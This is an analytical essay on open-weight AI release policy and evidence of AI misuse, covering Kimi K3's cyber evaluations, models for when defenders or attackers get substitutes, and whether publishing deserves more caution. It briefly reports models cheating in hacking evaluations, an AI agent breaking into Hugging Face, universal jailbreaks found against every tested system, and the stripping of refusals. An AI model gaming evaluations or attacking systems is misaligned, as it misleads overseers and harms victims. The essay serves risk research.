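The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. That is more than twenty times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model has. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledged that the model was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and promised the full weights by 27 July.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills and published the results four days before the weights came out, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model of the month before, and step 28.5 for the leading American models.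 K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's code engine, K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence that K3 could attack well-run companies. Moonshot had set K3's release date before the institutes published their findings, and kept to it. Moonshot also published tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

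Few people can run K3 themselves, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk from the largest open models lowering barriers comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But people can also rent access. On release day, Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already offering K3 through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Those companies can monitor their customers and close accounts, which nobody can do to a group running K3 on its own chips.

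K3 also came with a licence that requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. This requirement protects Moonshot's income, but a criminal has little reason to obey it.

### How far behind open models are

A developer that withholds its weights can expect someone else to release a comparable open model eventually. Several organisations have estimated how long this takes by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as the best open one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produced three of the estimates below, all listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The fourth comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

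| Source | Published | Skill tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking estimates don't show that the gap grew after July, because they use different tests and different open models. On its own tests, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6 to 10 months, where it had been for most of 2025. The gap also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short hacking problems, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model nearly seven months older.

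UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If the latest estimate of the gap applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026. But the institute warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

A model that lags by half a year can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The attacks needed only one click from the victim and worked against six releases of the browser. Landolt and colleagues had warned of this use of patches, and people can use GLM-5.3 for it without any developer monitoring them.

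### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was an estimate of marginal risk, or the harm that this particular release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to estimate it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their six steps, as summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), are to:

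1. specify the threat;
2. assess the risk that exists without open models;
3. assess the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add;
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against that added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Applying these steps to earlier research on the dangers of open models, they often found the evidence lacking.

The gpt-oss paper is strongest on the threat, the comparison with other models and the uncertainties, and has much less on defences. As Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, it measures added risk only by test scores. Scores leave out cost, for example. UK AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, each task cost $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. By score alone, the cheaper model adds no risk on those tasks,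 but an attacker could run about 45 times as many of them for the same money.

As with GPT-2's staged release, the larger problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next, but here the releases come from different developers. Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that scores at most 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the best open model scores 40, the next can score 43 and the one after that 46. Ten releases can raise the score to 70 without any developer breaking the rule.

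The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. Wallace and colleagues raise the same problem about releases like their own, and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's "High" level does this, since OpenAI would not have released gpt-oss if the altered model had reached it, however many similar models were already available. The altered model may have been close to that level in some areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on one test of practical biological knowledge, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

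A fixed limit works only while other developers keep to a similar one. Once one of them releases a model above the limit, withholding similar models does little to keep that capability from attackers. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach "High" if progress continues at a similar pace.

Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models, so its marginal risk looks much larger when the baseline is open models than when it is closed ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which represented what attackers might get by tricking the hosted model. But OpenAI could suspend an attacker's account or withdraw o3, and it can do neither with gpt-oss. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to act at lower levels of dangerous capability when they plan an open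 release. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, helped write that recommendation.

### Who gets a substitute first

An overall figure for marginal risk can hide large differences between groups. Commey's model separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its AI model. Opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who could use the AI model for protection but often lack the adversaries' other ways of getting one.

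The developer chooses among four policies. It can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders access before a public release, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them immediately with minimal restrictions.

If the developer restricts the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. The baseline rates are again 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries get a substitute first about 58% of the time (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)). Opportunists' misuse is modeled as a continuing harm that grows when access becomes easier, with no waiting time.

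To compare the delays, Commey adds up each group's future years of access and gives later years less weight, at a discount rate of 0.35 a year. A group that has the model from the first day gets 1/0.35, or about 2.86 discounted years. A group that must find a substitute at rate λ gets

λ / (0.35 × (λ + 0.35))

which is about 2.09 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Restriction therefore costs the adversaries about 0.77 discounted years and defenders about 0.95. In general, it gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

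In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model it had been testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The staff finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. As Commey cautions, nobody ran a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from this case how often safeguards obstruct defenders or how much GLM-5.2 helped.

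### Why faster adversaries don't settle the matter

Restriction can be the better policy even when it delays defenders more than adversaries. In the example above, adversaries still lose 0.77 discounted years of access. If a year of access let them do more than about 1.24 times as much harm as it let defenders prevent, restriction would reduce harm overall, even without counting opportunists.

Opportunists strengthen the case for restriction because they have few substitutes. A year after a release, sophisticated adversaries and defenders have gained only part of the model's usefulness to them, because some would have found a substitute by then anyway. If opportunists would otherwise have found nothing, they have gained nearly all of its usefulness to them. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, which can outweigh any difference in how quickly the two sides find substitutes.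 In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps adversaries more because the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

The case for release is strongest when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, since withholding another copy doesn't weaken that state. The developer then has to weigh the benefits of release, including help to defenders, against extra misuse by opportunists and the fact that a release can't be undone.

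Safeguards might reduce that extra misuse. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence. The 62% may be optimistic, because Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, and people already share "uncensored" versions of other open models. Once one skilled person has posted such a version, opportunists can use it without removing the safeguards themselves.

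Opportunists may also have more substitutes than assumed. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. If that continues, withholding a model will delay many opportunists too, but not stop them permanently. A year's delay could still be very valuable if defenders used the time.

### How long a head start needs to be

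A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a steady rate of μ a year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years. At any moment *t*, the chance that defenders finish in the next instant is μ × e^(−μ*t*) times the length of that instant. The chance that adversaries still have nothing is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end gives

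μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would win a race with no deadline, and the rest is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

The table uses an illustrative μ of 2, which means defenders take six months on average. Commey's baseline is slightly faster, at 2.5.

| Window | Adversaries' rate λ | Defenders first | Adversaries first | Neither before release |
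|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.95 | 35% | 17% | 48% |
| 6 months | 0.95 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| 6 months | 2.85 | 38% | 54% | 9% |

With a three-month window, the deadline is the biggest problem, because in nearly half of cases the public release comes before either side is ready. Doubling the window to six months helps a good deal. Extra time helps much less if adversaries search three times as fast, because defenders would then win only 41% of the time even with no deadline.

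With the same μ and the lower λ, Project Glasswing's nine weeks would give defenders about a 27% chance. The formula covers one typical defender, so it can't represent results as uneven as Glasswing's, where Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws while many volunteer projects fell behind. It also assumes that selected defenders don't leak the model, but outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the first day.

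Developers of open models can offer a head start too. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 before releasing the weights, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used the model once the weights were public. Under the formula, the scans help only as far as maintainers can fix the flaws before the weights are released, so Commey recommends tying the release date to results such as tested patches.

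The disagreement over open models is partly about this speed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, arguing that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because a defence may protect millions once it is ready, but each hospital still has to install it.

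### How far to trust the model

With the baseline inputs, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. All the inputs are assumptions, and many have never been measured.

To see how much the assumptions matter, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of values that Commey allowed for each input, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, compared with 33.4% for open weights with safeguards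 in the wider case.

The amount of opportunistic misuse affected how often controlled access was best more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries did. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. That share fell from 25.3% with the slowest quarter of adversaries to 12.9% with the fastest. Developers who argue for release because foreign spies will soon have a similar model are therefore relying on the less influential input.

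In the model, access is all or nothing, but real substitutes are often partial. GLM-5.3 was worse than the best closed models at hacking in general, but it could turn Firefox patches into attacks, so attackers already had what they needed for that task.

It also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently and at a steady rate. But one open release can supply both on the same day, which reduces any advantage that restriction gives adversaries. If adversaries' only route is an open model that always arrives after exactly six months, and μ is 2, defenders have a 63% chance of finishing first. If adversaries' waits instead vary randomly around the same six-month average, defenders' chance of finishing first within a six-month window is 43%, because some adversaries succeed in the first few weeks.

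The adversaries' rate also depends partly on what other developers publish. Moonshot's release of K3 made it easier for people whom American companies had refused to find substitutes, which weakened the case for those companies to keep withholding models of similar ability. Each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model would achieve little because others will soon release theirs, and each release strengthens that argument for the next developer. Developers can also have commercial reasons to withhold or release. A company that sells access profits from keeping its weights private, even if this delays no attacker, while one that wants its model to become the standard profits from releasing them, even if misuse harms other people.

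## Has the set of harmful uses grown? Evidence across fields

Shevlane and Dafoe's prediction was about AI as a whole, so no single release can confirm or refute it. Evidence for the whole field comes from tests of what models can do, records of what people have done with them, and some estimates of the resulting harm. The tests are the most thorough, but a model's score doesn't show that anyone has used it to cause harm.

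### What models can do in tests

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. At first, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025 they completed half, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and that year one model became the first to complete a task that usually requires more than ten years' experience.

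Evaluators also measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, using a method from the non-profit METR. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. This length indicates how difficult the task is, and the model itself may take much less time to finish it.

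The table gives estimates of how fast the time horizon for hacking has doubled. The Lyptus Research figures come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
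| Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Both groups found that progress had sped up. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had performed well above both of the institute's trends, though it was unclear whether this was the start of a faster trend.

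A model that can complete single tasks may still fail at a whole attack. If it has an independent 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. With an 80% chance at each step, it will succeed about once in nine. This helps explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found that AI could help with many parts of a cyberattack but couldn't reliably carry out a long one alone. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, AI agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

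That finding was soon out of date. By early May, two models, Mythos Preview and then GPT-5.5, had completed one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

The scores can overstate or understate what models can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can inflate their scores. But AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, and an attacker could pay for more. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the limit behind the February estimate as 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of words. Better supporting software can also improve results. When AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

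In biology and chemistry, the institute compares models with people who have doctorates or similar experience. These experts scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions, while the best models' score rose from roughly 23% in 2022 to roughly 61% in 2025. The best models also gave better advice than experts on experiments that had gone wrong. By mid-2025, this was true even when the question included a photograph.

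Models also help beginners plan laboratory work. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those using a leading model as for those using only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a 34% success rate in the model group. The same report found that models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

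The evidence for hands-on work is less clear, as the Active Site trial showed. AISI says novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who consulted it more did better. But people who ask more questions may also be more careful workers, which could partly explain their better results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found substantial uncertainty about how much these abilities raise real risk, given the practical barriers to making a weapon, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

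Safeguards are meant to keep some of these abilities from ordinary users, and the best ones have improved. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, in two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one that worked for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. But the testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, and safeguards against requests outside biology are often much easier to bypass. More capable models were not reliably better protected, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

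### What people have done with them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reviewed misuse outside the laboratory. Its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists growing use of deepfakes for fraud, more fake intimate images and criminals' active use of AI in cyberattacks. It cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in undressing women.

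Political manipulation shows the gap between test results and actual misuse. According to SOCRadar's summary, the report found that in experiments AI-written persuasion can change people's minds as well as human writing does, but that its use in real influence campaigns is documented and not yet widespread. Propagandists still need an audience, and many already have cheap human writers.

For biological weapons, the report mainly describes precautions. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. This shows that the companies were concerned about a capability, but it isn't evidence of an attack. The five cases Anthropic described in September 2026 are closer to observed misuse, though they involved worrying research and not a known weapon.

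In most of these categories, people are using AI to commit old crimes. Even in the fully automated ransomware operation of July 2026, only the automation was new, since human gangs had been committing the same crime for years.

We can't tell from the published counts which category has grown fastest. A developer's threat report covers the accounts the company caught and chose to write about. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model every year, and the company catches 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second. The number of cases it catches triples from 100 to 300, even though misuse hasn't changed. If the company spent the second year looking mainly for propaganda, propaganda would appear to be the fastest-growing category.

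Official counts have similar problems. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025, so its figure can't show a rise. Amazon's mislabelled reports inflated the American child-protection totals.

Showing that a kind of misuse now exists is easier than measuring its growth. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, although 62% of people surveyed at a security conference expected one within a year. Several cases have now been documented, and better record-keeping is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

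Harm is the hardest part to measure. The AI-related losses in the FBI's report include money that fraudsters would have stolen anyway. If a gang replaces its human writers with a chatbot, all its later thefts count as AI-related, even if it has no more victims than before. This will happen more as AI becomes common. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to adopt AI much as they had adopted electricity and computer networks, because at some point using such a technology is easier than avoiding it. The survey of children in 11 countries about sexual deepfakes is probably a better measure of added harm, because few of the people who made those pictures could have forged them by hand.

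### Scoring the forecasts of 2018

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They offered their scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might never happen, so scoring them as firm predictions would be unfair. But the scenarios are a useful check on hindsight because they were written before the events.

| Scenario in 2018 | Position by late 2026 |
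|---|---|
| Automated, personalised scams | Arrived |
| Realistic fake video and audio | Arrived, for fraud and sexual abuse as well as politics |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Arrived, with defenders the best-documented users |
| Automated hacking | Arrived, with a fully automated ransomware operation in 2026 |
| Automated influence campaigns | Documented but not widespread |
| Poisoning the data that AI systems learn from | Shown to be feasible in research |
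| Drone swarms and other robotic attacks | Little evidence either way from tests of language models |

The predictions about digital crime were fairly accurate, though some came true late. The five-year forecast period ended in early 2023, more than three years before the ransomware case. One scenario closely resembles later events. In it, large companies and governments first use AI to find flaws and secure their own systems. After a year or two, criminal groups in eastern Europe use the same methods to create ransomware called WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of older devices but not updated computers. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to large companies first, and by October 2026 researchers had tested an open-weight model that could turn fixes for Firefox into attacks on people who hadn't received them yet. Nothing on the scale of WannaLaugh has followed.

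Brundage and colleagues also warned of a possible "epidemic of intelligent computer viruses". The closest thing to one is the Toronto worm, which its makers kept on an isolated network.

The physical forecasts are harder to score because the main evaluators don't test for them. AISI's report covers general-purpose language models, whereas a drone swarm depends on navigation, hardware and explosives. Judging whether drone attacks have become easier requires military and police evidence, and the lack of a result from a language-model laboratory is very weak evidence either way.

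The largest omission by Brundage and colleagues was the sexual abuse of private individuals, which became one of the best-documented harms from generative AI. They mentioned the face-swapped pornography that appeared in late 2017, but under political security, as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. None of their scenarios involved classmates making such images of a schoolgirl. Their scenarios also left out toxins and pathogens designed with AI. They listed encryption only among the defences, and eight years later Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models to find weaknesses in it.

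These misses suggest that a list of foreseeable misuses will be incomplete, which supports Shevlane and Dafoe's prediction. They also show how much a forecast depends on who makes it. The workshop behind the 2018 report brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and the report's most accurate predictions were about harms in those fields.

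### When defenders gain more

The set of harmful uses can also shrink. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws that could have been used to break into Firefox, and DNA suppliers updated the screening that had missed redesigned proteins. Brundage and colleagues noted that email spam would be a much bigger problem if mail providers hadn't built good filters. But a repair usually blocks only one way of committing a type of crime, so someone who can no longer break into Firefox through an old flaw can look for a new one.

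In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give a reason to expect more than this endless repair. They find that when attackers and defenders both invest more, in some kinds of conflict the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. They count better tools for finding software flaws as investment, so their argument applies directly to models like Mythos Preview.

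In their simplest model, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender, searching separately, finds *D*. The defender has missed any particular flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally well. When each finds 10, the attacker has 9 useful ones. At 50 each the attacker has 25, the maximum, and after that the number falls, because the defender is finding nearly everything. At 100 each, the attacker has none.

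In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. But in November 2026, only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a known patch. The last column below shows the model's results if that share never rises.

| Flaws found by each side | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | If defenders fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 24 |
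| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 75 | 19 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

If attackers and defenders search equally, defenders gain the advantage only if they fix more than half of what they find. The 12% is too pessimistic for the long term, since many of those patches were still on the way, and companies such as Mozilla have done far better. But by this calculation, better searching alone doesn't bring about the later, defensive stage.

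The model's result also depends on the assumption that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers constantly write new code. Another assumption is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders because the flaws they repaired would more often be ones that attackers had also found. They considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for this reason.

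They also give general conditions sufficient for the shift. Fully protecting any one point must stop an attack there, and a defender who invests enough must be able to fully protect every point. At lower levels of investment, some gaps must remain for the attacker to use. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and do some damage if it succeeds at any point.

Software can meet these conditions if people install patches. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and pathogens for later work, but their conditions suggest what to expect from some other harms. A fake nude picture fails the first condition, because it humiliates the victim even when everyone knows it is fake. Phishing may resemble their example of missiles fired at a ship. Each defensive missile has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire ten times as many, ten times as many attacking missiles get through. Similarly,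 a filter that always catches 99% of scam messages lets through 10,000 out of a million and 100,000 out of ten million. To keep the number of victims steady as messages increase, defenders would have to catch a larger share of them.

### From capability to damage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people can judge how dangerous AI is from its test scores. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because new methods have to become products and organisations have to adopt them. This doesn't necessarily mean that criminal uses will spread slowly too.

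The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital may need a year to approve a new security tool that a criminal can try right away. The paper's argument about misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

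Their best example is again the automatic search for software flaws. Programs that do this have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. But companies and researchers mostly paid for them as defensive tools, and defenders could use them more effectively because they had better access to their own systems. Anyone who judged the danger only by comparing these programs with human hackers would have expected far more damage than occurred. For biological attacks, they want governments to make it harder to carry out the steps that come after getting instructions, such as obtaining materials.

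This objection is strong against predicting damage from capability but weaker against the claim that harmful uses multiply, which the history they recount supports. They write that the internet created entirely new classes of attack, that self-spreading programs completely upset the balance for a time, and that 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Defences eventually improved, but the new attacks had already done billions of dollars of damage. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the change to AI.

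The objection also depends on defenders having something to improve. Institutions can add checks to browsers, DNA orders and bank payments. An app store or school can limit how far a faked picture of a private person spreads, but can't do much about the harm once the victim's classmates have seen it.

### Cheaper crimes, more offenders and new harms

The best-supported finding is that AI has made existing crimes easier to commit. Making a convincing fake picture once took skill and hours of work, and now takes an app and a photograph. Turning a software fix into an attack has also become easier. The trend is likely to continue because, as AISI notes, the cost of developing a system with any given level of ability has historically fallen fast. But the evidence of how much additional crime this has caused is weak, particularly for fraud, where losses were large and growing before anyone counted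 AI's share.

The evidence that more people can now commit these crimes varies by field. It is strong for sexual images, and includes the arrests of teenagers in South Korea. It is moderate for hacking. Engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview, and open models are months behind the best closed ones, but nobody has counted attacks by newly capable people separately from attacks by experienced criminals. The evidence is weak for biological weapons. Novices with a model plan better on paper, but it is unclear how much better they do in the laboratory.

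The evidence for wholly new harms depends on how narrowly one defines a harm. Brundage and colleagues classed voice imitation as a new threat because most people can't mimic a voice well enough to fool anyone. A police officer might class it as a more convincing version of an old fraud. The number of new harms could range from none, if every AI crime is classed as theft, blackmail, sabotage or abuse, to one for each new program.

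A stricter test counts a harmful use as new only if nobody, however skilled or rich, could have done the same thing before. Most of the harms with known victims don't meet it. A good mimic could already impersonate some people, a patient forger could make a fake nude and blackmail someone with it, and a human gang could run a ransomware attack. The Toronto worm, the undisclosed attacks on cryptography, and the working virus genomes designed by AI come closest to meeting the test, but none of them has a known victim.

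There is therefore weak evidence that AI has already caused a wholly new kind of harm, and moderate evidence that it has made some new kinds possible. Such harm would also be the hardest to detect. If a spy agency read messages through an unknown weakness, its victims would not know to complain, so the lack of known victims is less reassuring for cryptography than for fraud.

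## Does growth in harmful uses call for more caution in publishing?

The range of harmful uses has grown, but that alone doesn't tell researchers what to withhold. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* goes from the prediction to the advice without spelling out every step in between. The argument needs something like the following:

1. Nobody can undo a publication.
2. Later tools can make an old result more dangerous.
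3. The harms known today therefore understate the harm a publication will eventually do.
4. Researchers should therefore hold back more than today's harms suggest.

It is mostly true that publication is permanent and that old results can become more dangerous. But concluding that researchers should hold back results requires further assumptions, which are true of only some research.

### Permanent releases and changing dangers

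Crootof compares publication to opening Pandora's box. The comparison fits papers, code and weights, but not hosted access, which a developer can withdraw. Anthropic did this for every Fable 5 user in June 2026.

A permanent release doesn't have to lead to misuse. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) argue that criminals must first hear of a capability and believe in it, turn it into something they can use, and find that it pays well enough to continue. They call this process an "access ratchet" because wider access generally can't be reversed. When they wrote, Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product. The delay didn't prove the method was harmless, since one well-made app could have given many more people access to it.

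Old results can become more dangerous. The hacking tool, for example, succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with newer language models. Two harmless pieces of research can also be dangerous when combined. For reasons like these, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow it. In 2019, some people thought GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but within months Grover and CTRL gave users more control.

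Results can become less dangerous too. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend forecasting whether a hazard will grow or shrink. A virus's published genome becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper to build DNA from scratch, while instructions for exploiting a software flaw become less useful once people install the patch. A worrying result may also prompt the work that makes it safer. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that mousepox with one added gene killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Some experts think the paper improved security, because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

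Later tools also help defenders make more use of old research, as when scientists used Evo 2 to search DNA samples for signs of danger. If unforeseen benefits grow as fast as unforeseen harms, the list of known harms is too short, but the right decision about publishing may stay the same. Lewis and colleagues still lean towards caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. This argument is convincing for a virus that could cause a pandemic, but much weaker for a program that writes fake reviews, because society can withstand a mistake of that kind.

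Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, apply this kind of caution narrowly. They sort biological data into five levels by how much they expect it to help an AI model learn dangerous skills, and leave the vast majority unrestricted. The top level covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. The proposal covers only newly created data. Approved scientists would run their code on the most sensitive data in a secure computing environment and take out only checked results. The team assumes that laboratory measurements are more dangerous than genetic sequences alone, but acknowledges that some models already use sequences to predict how well viruses will do. If sequences turn out to be enough for models to learn dangerous skills, the controls will protect less, because many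 sequences are already public.

### What a year's delay is worth

Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision its quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that people could preserve or clear for farming. Clearing it can't be undone, so preserving it for now lets people learn what the forest is worth before they decide. The quasi-option value is what they gain by waiting instead of making the better of the two final decisions today.

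The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose publishing a result now is worth 100, and publishing it a year late is worth 90. With probability *p*, a harmful use costing 600 appears within the year. If the author has waited, they then never publish, and gain and lose nothing. On average, the two choices are worth:

- publish now: 100 − 600*p*
- wait a year: 90 × (1 − *p*)

Waiting is better once *p* exceeds 10/510, or about 2%. At 5%, publishing now is worth 70 and waiting is worth 85.5, so the quasi-option value is 15.5. A small chance of serious harm can therefore justify waiting even when publishing now would do more good than harm on average.

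The case for waiting is weaker if attackers are likely to get the knowledge anyway. If they would have it in 80% of cases, publishing adds a fifth of the harm, or 120, and waiting is better only if *p* exceeds about 33%. If they would have it in more than 83% of cases, the added harm is smaller than the benefit, and waiting is never better.

Growing capability can raise both the chance of a harmful use and the chance that attackers already have the knowledge. Suppose better tools raise the first from 2% to 20% and the second from zero to 80%. The harmful use is now ten times as likely, yet the case for publishing immediately is stronger. Growth in harmful uses is therefore not enough to justify more caution, because the decision also depends on how quickly attackers are learning for themselves.

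The illustration assumes the danger ends if nothing happens within the year. If it doesn't end, the author faces the same choice again and may keep postponing, which is one way precaution can become the paralysis Crootof warns about. Attackers' own progress limits how long a delay is useful. The table below applies Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated attackers to the same figures, looking one year ahead each time.

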